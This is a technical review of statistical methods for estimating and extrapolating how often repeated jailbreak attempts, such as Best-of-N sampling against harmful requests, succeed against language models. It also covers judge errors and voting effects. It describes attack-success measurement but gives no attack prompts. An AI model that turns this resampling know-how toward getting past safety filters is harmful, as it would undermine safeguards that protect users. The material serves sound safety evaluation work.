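The constraint was useful for a different question, how large an input the experimenter needs to reach 95% of the plateau. Unlike a rising curve, a curve that dips can cross that level several times. The average curve from the best Gaussian process dipped somewhere in 70% of fits. Its 95% intervals for the crossing contained the true value only 64% of the time, compared with 94% for the penalised spline. Forcing the Gaussian process curves to rise after fitting did not help, as coverage was 61%. Navabi and Takoudis note that part of the gap arose because their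 Gaussian processes treated estimated settings as known. An evaluator who wants to know how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate has the same reason to prefer a rising curve.

With the penalty, the fit also depended again on the analyst's choices. Multiplying or dividing the penalty's two prior scales by five moved the fitted curve by 0.035 to 0.066 at the point where it changed most, which is about as large as the model's typical error. The fit also had much more data than five runs per budget would provide. The noise in each measurement was 0.1, about what 20 runs give for a true rate of 30%, so 20 measurements correspond to about 400 runs, compared with 30 in the six-budget example.

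### A logistic spline against isotonic regression

A spline can also beat isotonic regression when data are plentiful. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a system in which three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. The system accepts their answer if it can show that the answer is reliable enough, and otherwise passes the question to a person. Showing this requires an estimate of how quickly the chance of a correct answer changes between similar debates, which the system gets from a fitted curve.

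The researchers tried isotonic regression and a logistic spline model on 8,312 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The spline model fits splines to the log-odds of a correct answer, so its predicted probabilities stay between 0 and 1. It used eight knots per predictor and a penalty.

| | Logistic spline | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the system answered itself | 29.8% | 21.8% |
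| Questions it answered wrongly | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Largest change between similar debates | 0.122 | 0.285 |

The system answered over a third more questions with the spline than with isotonic regression, and about 2% of the accepted answers were wrong in both cases. This is weak evidence about the constraint because the spline had two predictors, the leading answer's share of the vote and its margin over the runner-up, and isotonic regression had only the vote share. Wang and colleagues credit the margin for the spline's advantage.

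The criterion also favours smooth curves, because the system becomes more cautious when the fitted curve changes sharply between similar debates. An isotonic fit changes only in jumps. These jumps are a drawback if the analyst needs the curve's slope, but they are weak evidence about which method gives more accurate rates at the tested budgets.

Extra flexibility brought almost no improvement when two monotone curves were compared using the same predictor. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of training compute. They compared an I-spline, passed through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, with a simpler S-shaped curve. On models released after the data used for fitting, the two had practically the same loss. The share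 of models under the fitted curve missed its target by an average of 2.41 percentage points for the I-spline and 2.21 for the S-curve. Since the extra flexibility brought so little with thousands of models, it is unlikely to be justified with 30 runs.

### Broken power laws have knots too

Some analysts prefer a formula to a spline because a formula seems to leave fewer choices. A broken power law, however, is very close to a spline with movable knots. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, describe it as a smooth chain of power laws. If x is the budget itself and y the failure rate, the version with one break is

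y = c + a·x^(−b) · (1 + (x/e)^(1/s))^(−s·Δb)

Well below e, the failure rate minus its floor c falls like x^(−b), and well above e it falls like x^(−(b + Δb)). The parameter s determines how gradual the change is. With c = 0 and s close to zero, a plot of log y against log x consists of two straight lines that meet at e, which is a linear spline with one knot.

The formula keeps success below 100%, but the estimates still depend on the position of the break. If we fit the sharp version to the logarithms of the failure rates in the six-budget example, with the break at 4, 8 or 16 attempts, the fitted success rate is 56%, 53% or 29% at 16 attempts and 81%, 85% or 94% at 64. The range at 64 is much narrower than for the linear splines, but the range at 16 is wider. With the break at 4, the fitted success rate would fall from 9% to −3% over the first two doublings without the standard requirement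 that b not be negative. Imposing that requirement barely changes the estimates at 16 and 64.

Analysts normally estimate the break from the data and choose the number of breaks by cross-validation. But even with one break, the full formula has six parameters (a, b, c, e, s and Δb), so fitting it to six budgets leaves no data to check the fit. The curve can also stop being monotone, because a negative enough Δb makes failures rise again after the break.

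Lee and colleagues also point out that when the observed part of a curve is flat, it may have reached its final level or may be about to steepen. Better fitting cannot resolve this, because the same data can support both readings, and the position of the next break is then a guess.

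## What can be said about budgets larger than any tested?

An evaluator who stops at 32 attempts may want to know how often an attacker would succeed with 64 or 1,000. The shape constraints help little here. If the curve rises, we know only that success at 64 attempts is at least as high as at 32. In the six-budget example, this puts ASR@64 between 80% and 100%, assuming the raw rate at 32 is exact.

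Concavity can lower the upper limit, because the gain per attempt beyond 32 cannot exceed the gain per attempt between 16 and 32. It doesn't in the example, because the concave fit from zero and the concave splines would all pass 100% before 64 attempts. The limit is useful only if the curve has nearly levelled off. For instance, if the true rates were 70% at 16 attempts and 75% at 32, ASR@64 could be at most 85%. But five runs per budget cannot show that a curve has levelled off, since each rate has a standard error of about 20 points.

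### Limits from the attempt model

The attempt model, in which each task has a fixed success probability p and attempts are independent, allows a tighter upper limit. Let q be the failure rate at n attempts. The failure rate at k attempts is lowest if all tasks are equally hard, when it is q^(k/n). At the other extreme, every task that survives n attempts is unbreakable, and the failure rate stays at q. Singh and Singh prove that for any k above n,

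q^(k/n) ≤ failure rate at k ≤ q

If the failure rate q is 0.2 at 32 attempts, it is between 0.04 and 0.2 at 64 attempts, so ASR@64 is between 80% and 96%. At 320 attempts, the upper limit on success is 99.99999%, which is too close to 100% to be useful.

The evaluator doesn't know q. One failure in five runs gives an exact binomial 95% confidence interval for q of 0.5% to 72%. Squaring the lower end and keeping the upper one puts ASR@64 between 28% and almost 100%. This interval is valid for any success distribution, but it is very wide.

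The same inequality shows that no success distribution can produce the concave fit in the example. That fit has a success rate of 40% at 16 attempts, so the failure rate at 32 must be at least 0.6² = 36% and the success rate at most 64%, but the fitted value is 73%. The isotonic fit exceeds its limit by more. Its value at 16 attempts allows at most 51% success at 32, but the fitted value is 80%. Neither curve is a sound starting point for an extrapolation that relies on the model.

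Curves consistent with the model can fit the example data about equally well and still disagree at larger budgets. If every task has a per-sample success probability of p = 0.036, ASR@64 is 90% and ASR@1000 is 100%. If 80% of tasks have p = 0.05 and the rest are unbreakable, ASR@64 is 77% and ASR@1000 is 80%. The observed counts are only about 1.1 times as probable under the first distribution as under the second.

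### Five attempts determine five moments

A larger evaluation could tell those two distributions apart, but some disagreements would remain however many tasks it had. Suppose an evaluator makes n attempts on each of a practically unlimited number of tasks and counts the successes on each. The share of tasks with c successes is the average over tasks of

C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n−c)

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of a given number of successes in n attempts is a polynomial in p with powers up to p^n. The success counts therefore determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, called the first n moments of the distribution of p, and nothing else about it. The failure rate at k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which involves powers up to p^k. The counts determine this average when k is at most n, which is why the direct estimator works there. When k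 is larger than n, the failure rate also depends on moments that the counts don't determine.

Singh and Singh prove that for every k above n, two success distributions can have exactly the same counts but different failure rates at k. Adding tasks makes estimates of the first n moments more precise, but estimating the next moment requires more attempts per task.

Their method gives a simple example for five attempts per task. Suppose each possible count, from zero to five successes, occurs on one-sixth of the tasks. At least three very different success distributions produce exactly these counts. In one, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In another, there are only three kinds of task, with p = 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887, making up 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18 of the total. In the last, one task in 12 never breaks, one in 12 always does, and the others are divided equally between p = 0.276 and p = 0.724.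 Their failure rates are:

| Attempts | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of task | 16.7% | 8.4% | 2.5% | 0.07% | 0.0002% |
| Evenly spread | 16.7% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| One in 12 never breaks | 16.7% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The top and bottom rows show the lowest and highest failure rates consistent with these counts, which are the ends of the identified interval at each budget. At ten attempts, twice the number tested, the interval is only 1.5 points wide. At 100 attempts, the share of tasks still unbroken could be anywhere from about two in a million to one in 12.

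One exception is when every task either always breaks or never does. With five runs per task, every success count is then zero or five. No other distribution of success rates produces only those counts, so the curve must be flat at every budget.

The same problem arose in the 1960s, when Frederic Lord wanted to know how ability varied among people who had each answered only a few test questions. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that, with t trials per person, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t), however many people take the test. The error is the average distance the estimated success probabilities would have to move to match the true ones. For five trials the limit is 0.05. A forecast for 64 attempts depends on whether the hardest tasks have success probabilities near zero or near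 1/64 (about 0.016), and five trials per task may be too few to tell these apart.

If each of the six budgets in the example is tested on fresh tasks, unlimited runs would give the failure rate at only those six budgets, the largest being 32 attempts. Making 32 attempts on every task would give 32 moments, and with them the failure rate at every budget up to 32.

### The width of the gap in real data

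To see how much this matters in practice, Singh and Singh used a public collection with 10,000 answers from Llama 3 models to each problem. They treated the observed success frequencies as the true ones and calculated the counts that an unlimited number of such problems would give with 16 or 64 attempts each. They then calculated the lowest and highest failure rates at 1,000 attempts that those counts allow. They used problems from MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school mathematics) and CodeContests (competitive programming).

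| Problems and model | Failure at 1,000 | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B model | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B model | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B model | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B model | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With data from only 16 attempts, the highest possible failure rate at 1,000 attempts is between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and benchmark. A larger ratio doesn't imply a wider range of success rates. The ratio is largest for the 70B model on MATH, where ASR@1000 is between 92% and almost 100%, and smallest for CodeContests, where it is between 22% and 50%. The ratio matters when estimating how many tasks will still fail after 1,000 attempts, and the difference in percentage points matters when reporting a success rate.

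The ranges from 64 attempts are narrow, but they assume an unlimited number of tasks. Singh and Singh simulated the simple limits based on q for evaluations with 100 to 150 tasks and 16 attempts per task. For the 8B model on MATH, the typical 95% interval for ASR@1000 ran from 58% to 100%. An interval that used all the counts, not just the number of unbroken tasks, would be narrower, but they have not implemented one.

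Tasks whose per-attempt success rate p lies between 1/k and 1/n cause much of the difficulty in extrapolating from n attempts to k, because they rarely break in n attempts but often do in k. Yet their share of the failures does not reliably predict the width of the range. On GSM8K, all the failure at 1,000 attempts came from one such problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000. The model solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, so 64 attempts were enough to isolate the hard one. In a separate test with invented data, Singh and Singh kept the hard tasks fixed and varied only the easy ones, and the relative width of the range from 16 attempts changed by a factor of 28.

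All of this takes the counts as exact, and sampling error makes matters worse. Brown and Grabovsky (2024), in *On feasibility of extrapolation of completely monotone functions*, study curves with the shape that the attempt model gives the failure curve. Suppose two such curves agree to within a small relative error ε on a range from a to b. At a later point x, they can differ by roughly ε^γ, where

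γ = (2/π) · arcsin((b − a)/(x − a))

If the tested range starts at zero, γ is 1/3 at twice the largest tested budget and about 0.06 at ten times it. Ignoring constants, which the theorem does not give, an error of 1% within the range can become 22% at twice the range and 75% at ten times. Halving the possible error at twice the range would require eight times the precision within the range, and therefore about 64 times as many runs. These figures are for the worst case, a pair of curves chosen to disagree as much as possible. Real curves may give smaller errors, but an evaluator who relies on that is assuming something about tasks on which no attack has yet succeeded.

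### The power-law forecast of 2024

The first widely used assumption was that a straight line on logarithmic axes stays straight. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests and fitted

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b)

The forecasts used the first 1,000 attempts to predict success at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The mean error was 4.6 percentage points overall, with 4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final success rate.

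The distribution of per-attempt success probability p across tasks may explain a power law. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) derive one for any distribution whose density near zero is proportional to p^(α−1). After k attempts, most of the tasks where every attempt has failed have p below about 1/k. The share of all tasks with p that low is proportional to k^(−α), so the failure rate falls like k^(−α) once k is large. With α = 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut the failure rate to about a third. When success is close to 100%, −log(ASR) nearly equals the failure rate, so the formula of Hughes and colleagues has the same form, with b in place of α.

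The exponent depends on tasks with p close to zero, and a short evaluation gives the least information about those tasks. For any fixed number of attempts per task, Singh and Singh construct two success distributions that give identical counts, although one has an exponent of 1 and the other 2.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object to the way researchers fit such lines. Ordinary regression treats the points as independent and equally precise, but estimates at different k come from the same attempts and have different variances. Some curves may not follow a power law, and those that do may follow it only at large k, so a line fitted at small k can have the wrong slope. Kazdan and colleagues write out a regression of log success on log k, and its forecasts often exceeded 100%. The formula of Hughes and colleagues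 cannot give forecasts above 100%, but the other objections apply to it too.

### Beta-binomial forecasts

Kazdan and colleagues instead assume a shape for the whole success distribution. In their beta-binomial model, the density of p is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), and the failure rate at k attempts is

β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)

Each factor is the chance that a task that has survived so far survives the next attempt. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, a new task breaks at the first attempt with probability 9.1%. A task that has survived ten attempts breaks at the next with probability 2.8%, and one that has survived 100 with probability 0.4%. The failure rate falls like k^(−α) at large k, so the model approaches a power law there while also describing the early part of the curve.

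The model has only two parameters, which Bay and Yearick show can be described by the average success rate, α/(α+β), and the correlation between two attempts on the same task, 1/(α+β+1). Both come from the first two moments, and the assumed shape determines every higher moment, so two attempts on each of very many tasks would be enough to determine the whole curve.

To estimate α and β, Kazdan and colleagues maximise the probability of the observed counts. For s successes in b attempts on one task, that probability is

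C(b, s) · B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. This avoids treating zero successes in b attempts as proof that p is zero. They tested the method on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 attempts per task to establish the true curves. For budgets from 10 to 1,000 attempts, its forecasts were generally closer to the truth than those of the older methods. The comparison does not isolate the beta assumption, however, because their method also gave more attempts to the harder tasks and the older methods did not. They also point out that with unlimited attempts on the same tasks, the forecast converges to the best-fitting beta curve, which need not be the true one.

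Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a variant called SABER. It takes the failure rate at n attempts directly from the data and uses the beta fit only for the exponent:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

ASR@1000 was forecast from 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, for 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that uses each task's raw success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^1000.

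The baseline is easy to beat because it forecasts almost no rise in attack success after 100 attempts. A task with one success in 100 has a raw rate of 0.01, which the formula turns into a 99.996% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, while a task with no successes stays at zero. The forecast is therefore almost exactly the share of tasks already broken. The 1.66 points are still a good result, and they are better evidence for SABER than the comparison with the baseline.

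SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. In the worst case, the baseline gives a success rate of about 67% at 100 attempts. SABER forecast 82.5% at 1,000 attempts, and the true figure was 88.6%. These numbers imply a fitted exponent of about 0.28, whereas 0.46 would have matched the true figure. The difference has a larger effect on the estimated number of attempts an attacker needs. If the exponent stayed constant, reaching 95% would take about 93,000 attempts with the fitted exponent and about 6,000 with the correct one.

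Feng and colleagues tested that use of the formula on three combinations, starting from 200 attempts. The forecast budgets for 95% success were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true budgets were 484, 320 and 223. None of these budgets is far beyond 200 attempts. They also predicted ASR@50 from ten attempts per task, with errors of 0.3 and 1.8 points for two combinations in which success levelled off early.

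### When the beta shape is wrong

A good fit to the counts does not show that the beta shape is right. The evenly spread distribution in the five-attempt example is a beta distribution with α = β = 1. An analyst who fitted a beta-binomial model to those counts would get this distribution and a perfect fit, even if one task in 12 was unbreakable. The six-budget example has a similar problem on a smaller scale. A beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 20 fits it almost as well as the two distributions tried earlier, and forecasts 76% at 64 attempts and 98% at 1,000.

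Singh and Singh checked the model against the collection with 10,000 answers per problem. They added half a success and half a failure to each problem's record, so that a problem with no observed successes did not count as impossible. They then fitted the model to the counts expected from 64 attempts and forecast the failure rate at 1,000 attempts.

| Problems and model | Reference failure rate | Beta-binomial forecast |
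|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B model | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| MATH, 70B model | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| CodeContests, 70B model | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GSM8K, 70B model | 0.21% | 0.001% |

These forecasts look fairly accurate as success rates, with no error much above four percentage points. But three of the implied failure rates are too high by 6% to 43%, and the one for GSM8K is too low by a factor of about 200. The GSM8K set has one very hard problem among many easy ones, and a beta distribution that fits the easy ones gives almost no probability to a problem that hard. With enough MATH problems, the counts from 64 attempts would nearly have determined the answer without an assumed shape for the distribution, so assuming one made the MATH forecast worse.

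Other researchers found a misfit in attack data. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports results for up to 100 attempts, after which a large share of requests had never produced a success. A beta distribution gives no weight to p = 0 exactly, so the researchers added a separate group of unbreakable tasks:

failure rate at k = p₀ + (1 − p₀) · (beta-binomial failure rate at k)

Here p₀ is the share of unbreakable tasks. The model still fitted badly. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail rarely succeeded, and the researchers concluded that "the mixture assumption is the part that breaks". Adding p₀ also makes the forecast depend on a quantity that no finite evaluation can measure without further assumptions. A task that has failed 100 times may be unbreakable, or it may have p = 0.001 and a 63% chance of breaking within 1,000 attempts.

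### Beta mixtures from five trials

A more flexible option is to combine several beta distributions, so that easy and hard tasks can each have their own. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, give the h-th component a weight w_h and use

ASR@k = 1 − Σ w_h · B(α_h, β_h + k) / B(α_h, β_h)

They choose the number of components with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit but penalises extra parameters. Their data are unusually relevant here, because they fitted the model to just five trials per task. They forecast success at 60 attempts and compared the result with an estimate from 80 recorded trials, for 104 combinations of model and benchmark. The mean errors, in percentage points, were:

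| Benchmarks | Combinations | Tasks per benchmark | Raw rates | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics contests | 80 | 30 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| Five other mathematics contests | 20 | 30 to 53 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Graduate-level questions | 4 | 3,600 | 17.9 | 1.6 |

The raw-rate forecast again amounts to assuming that the curve stops rising, here after five attempts. The mixture was much more accurate, and was most accurate with 3,600 tasks, though the models and question difficulty also differed. Running ten trials per task instead of five reduced its error on the first four contests only from 4.6 to 3.8 points.

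These results are mostly further evidence about the ordinary beta-binomial model, because the fits rarely used the mixture's extra flexibility. A mixture of H beta distributions has 3H − 1 parameters, and five trials per task determine only five moments, so the data can support at most two components. The criterion chose a single component in every fit to five trials of the graduate-level questions, and in 95% of all fits, including those with more trials.

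Tironi and colleagues also calculated 95% intervals. For one contest with 30 tasks, the intervals for success at 60 attempts were 25 points wide on average and contained the 80-trial estimate for all 20 models. This was a fairly easy test because the intervals account for the chance choice of 30 tasks from a larger population, whereas the 80-trial estimates came from the same 30 tasks. The intervals are also calculated on the assumption that the beta shape is correct, so they would not reveal a failure like the one on GSM8K.

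### A curve with no fixed exponent

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that attack success does not follow a clean power law at all. The argument starts from a physical analogy in which each request has a barrier that an attempt must cross. For the curve, the important assumption is that log p is roughly normally distributed across tasks. If −log p has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the failure rate at N attempts is approximately

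average over z of exp(−N · e^(−μ + σz))

where z has a standard normal distribution. A log-normal distribution has far fewer extremely hard tasks than a beta distribution with the same kind of spread. On logarithmic axes, the failure curve therefore keeps getting steeper, and its local exponent grows roughly in proportion to log N. In Biroli's data, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of settling.

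Biroli fitted the log-normal model to tests with up to 100 variations of each of 400 harmful requests and forecast the failure rate at up to 10,000 variations. For two open models, the typical error was a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and nearly 2 for the beta model. The log-normal model also gave better forecasts when Biroli used stricter judges, fitted both models to half of the requests and forecast the other half.

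This is good evidence about the shape of the success distribution, but weak evidence about forecasting from few attempts. Biroli's fit used 30,000 answers per request (300 to each of the 100 variations), three times the number of attempts in the longest forecast. An evaluator with five or even 100 answers per task would know much less about the hard tasks.

A rising exponent would explain why so many beta forecasts of success are too low. If the true failure curve steepens, a curve with a constant exponent falls too slowly and predicts too many unbroken tasks. SABER's errors were mostly underestimates of success, as were the beta-binomial errors on MATH and CodeContests. Underestimating attack success is dangerous because it makes the model look safer than it is. The errors on GSM8K were an exception, so a simple correction won't work.

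At very large budgets, the curve for a fixed list of requests depends on the hardest one. Once the attack has succeeded on all the others, the failure rate is (1 − p)^N divided by the number of requests, where p is the success probability for the hardest request, and it falls exponentially. Some researchers have reported an exponential phase in attack curves, which Biroli attributes to the limited number of requests in the benchmark. Biroli found that this phase began later when the benchmark had more requests. A forecast for the same 400 requests can therefore differ from a forecast for the larger population they represent, even if the model is right.

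Judge errors also matter more at large budgets. One of Biroli's automated judges marked 4.4% of answers as successful attacks, and another marked 0.3% of the same answers. People who checked samples of these positive verdicts agreed with 14% of the first judge's and 79% of the second's. A judge that wrongly marks one failed attempt in 1,000 as a success would make 63% of unbreakable tasks appear broken within 1,000 attempts. None of these models can correct for such errors, because each estimates the chance that the judge records a success.

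## When does success fall as the budget grows, and would a few runs show it?

ASR@k cannot fall as k grows, because one successful attempt is enough. Measured curves fall when the evaluator scores one chosen answer instead of the best one, or when a larger budget changes the attempts. In those cases, isotonic regression wrongly keeps the fitted curve from falling, and five runs per budget will rarely be enough to reveal the mistake.

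### When only the last answer counts

McFadyen and colleagues got rising curves because they credited each run with its best answer. Scoring the last answer instead lowered results most on HealthBench, where models often reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It didn't lower results on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct fix kept it. In a small pilot, a language model that picked one of the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. Scoring the best answer suits an attacker who can test each answer and needs only one success, but someone who asks for medical advice will probably act on the last answer.

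Between two budgets, some runs go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so a lower score does not by itself mean a falling curve. The best-answer curve counts only the gains, but the last-answer curve also counts the losses and falls if they outnumber the gains.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured both. They studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They cut the working off after each step and made the model answer at once, which showed when a correct answer first appeared and whether it survived to the end. These are the accuracies of five models on MMStar, a set of questions about images:

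| Model | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at the first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 62.3% | 64.4% | 71.5% |
| MM-Eureka | 60.3% | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 64.1% | 65.6% | 76.7% |
| VL-Rethinker | 62.7% | 63.0% | 76.7% |
| R1-VL | 54.5% | 58.5% | 70.8% |

The gap between the last two columns is the share of questions on which the model had a correct answer and then lost it. This share ranged from 7% to 14%. Gains were more common than losses, so every model did slightly better with full reasoning than with none, and an evaluator who compared only these two budgets would see a small rise.

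The last column can't be achieved in practice, because stopping at the right moment requires knowing the answer. A model that keeps changing its guess will also be right at some point by luck. Caldarella and colleagues doubt that luck explains most of the losses, since losses were more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), where lucky guesses are easier. Simply shortening the reasoning did not prevent the losses.

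### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A curve can also fall because the model works differently when it has a larger budget. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, wrote 2,500 trivial counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and inserted up to five irrelevant mathematical statements into each. The answer was always two. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With irrelevant computer code instead of mathematics, it fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate on the code version as it reasoned for longer.

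They varied the length in two ways. In one experiment, they used the prompt or a setting to specify how much the model should reason. In the other, they collected five answers to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length. On questions with five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. There was no such fall when the prompt set the budget.

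The ranked answers are therefore weak evidence about budgets, and the evaluator has to set the budget to learn what a larger one does. An answer may be long because the model has gone wrong, in which case a lower cap would not have made it right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones, and that accuracy plotted against length often forms an inverted U. Some of those curves may reflect the same selection effect.

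Even the controlled results show only that such falls can happen. Gema and colleagues designed the questions to cause errors in the models of 2025, and accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high at every length.

### Majority votes and imperfect checkers

Many systems sample several answers and return the most common one, a method called self-consistency. More samples make the vote more predictable, which helps only if the model's most common answer is right. Suppose each question has just two possible answers, and the model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest:

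| Answers sampled | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote correct, easy questions | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Vote correct, hard questions | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 21.3% |
| Vote correct, all questions | 60.0% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| At least one answer correct, all questions | 60.0% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

Overall voting accuracy peaks at five answers and eventually falls to 50%, even though nearly every question soon has a correct answer among the samples. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that other mixtures of easy and hard questions can make the curve change direction many times, even infinitely often.

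With more than two possible answers, a correct answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several alternatives. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers from a small model to each of 500 mathematics problems. The vote was right on 45% of the problems, although the model was right more than half the time on only 20%. At least one of the 256 answers was right on 88% of the problems.

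Success labels alone therefore do not determine the voting curve. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example with 12 wrong responses in the pool. If all 12 give the same wrong answer, the expected voting accuracy is 20.5%, and if they all differ, it is 97.8%. An evaluator who plans to study voting has to save the answers as well as the success labels.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small models 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. A vote over all 64 answers was less accurate than one answer taken at random on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. Average accuracy still rose with voting, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second.

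Those percentages sound worse than they are. A vote over all 64 answers is either right or wrong on each question, so accuracy on a question falls whenever the most common answer is wrong and at least one of the 64 is right. On a multiple-choice test, nearly every question that a model usually gets wrong meets that condition. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that correct answers lost the vote on only 6.6% of problems in each of two tests. But Bahuguna's results show that a rising average can hide large losses, since accuracy on the worst-affected question fell by 47 percentage points.

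Automatic checkers cause a different problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies systems that keep generating solutions until one passes a check, such as a set of software tests. Tests with limited coverage will pass some wrong programs, and further attempts do not make these errors less likely.

If the system stops at the first program that passes, the share of tasks with a correct program still cannot fall as the budget grows. But the share with a wrong program that passed also grows, and the harm may outweigh the gain. Suppose half the tasks have a 50% chance of a correct program at each attempt and no false passes. The other half are impossible, but 5% of attempts at them pass by mistake. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the net value (correct minus wrong, as a share of all tasks) is 22.5%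 at one attempt, 37.6% at four, 29.9% at ten and 17.9% at 20. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten.

Accuracy can fall if the system generates all its answers and then returns the highest-scoring one, because a later wrong answer can score higher than a correct one.

### A target that changes between runs

With separate-budget data, something other than the budget may cause a fall in success. Evaluators often run the small budgets first because they take less compute. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success while the evaluator tests budgets of 1 to 8. The developer then updates a safety filter, and the chance drops to 2% before the runs at 16 and 32.

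| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate when tested | 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% | 28% | 48% |
| Isotonic fit with unlimited runs | 10% | 19% | 34% | 42% | 42% | 48% |

The fitted curve suggests that the attack has diminishing returns. Success does rise with the budget under both versions of the system, but the curve describes neither version. Running the budgets in random order would keep the update from being mistaken for an effect of budget, and recording each run's date and system version would let the analyst separate the two versions.

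A defence that reacts during a run has a milder effect. If the system locks an attacker out after ten failures, the curve flattens at ten attempts but does not fall, because earlier successes still count.

### Copied attempts and judge errors

Two other faults distort the curve without making it fall. The first is duplicate attempts, which can happen when the evaluator reuses a random seed or switches off the randomness in the model's output. If k attempts include only m different ones, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With p = 0.1, ten different attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, but ten copies of one attempt give only 10%, so the curve for copies is flat from the start.

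This can happen without anyone noticing. *Depth, Not Breadth* describes a case where a hundred recorded attempts were in effect one attempt repeated, and recommends checking what share of the responses are distinct.

The evaluator has to check both the responses and the settings to identify the fault. A flat curve is not enough, because a set of tasks that always break or never break also produces one. Identical responses are not conclusive either, since a filter may block every attempt with the same refusal.

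Ordinary random sampling doesn't seem to have this issue. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions of 256 answers per problem and found that each problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. They estimated the extra correlation between attempts in the same session at 0.0007, where 0 means the attempts are independent and 1 means they all succeed or fail together.

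Successive answers within one long run are more likely to repeat each other. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, 90% of the gain from allowing more submissions came within the first three on FrontierMath and HealthBench, and within the first 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. A budget of 100 submissions may therefore contain only a few different ideas.

Judge errors have the opposite effect, because false successes accumulate over the attempts. If the errors are independent, false successes follow the same formula as real ones, so the curve rises and flattens as a real one would, and no test of its shape can detect the errors.

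Nguyen and colleagues found that judges can diverge widely when attempts are repeated. They sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B, an older open model. With one response per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. With 100 responses per request, a judge that looked only for refusal phrases marked all 50 requests as successes, a trained classifier marked 80%, and a language model with detailed instructions marked 50%. One researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. Much of the rise was therefore probably real, but the refusal-phrase judge made it look more than twice as large as it was.

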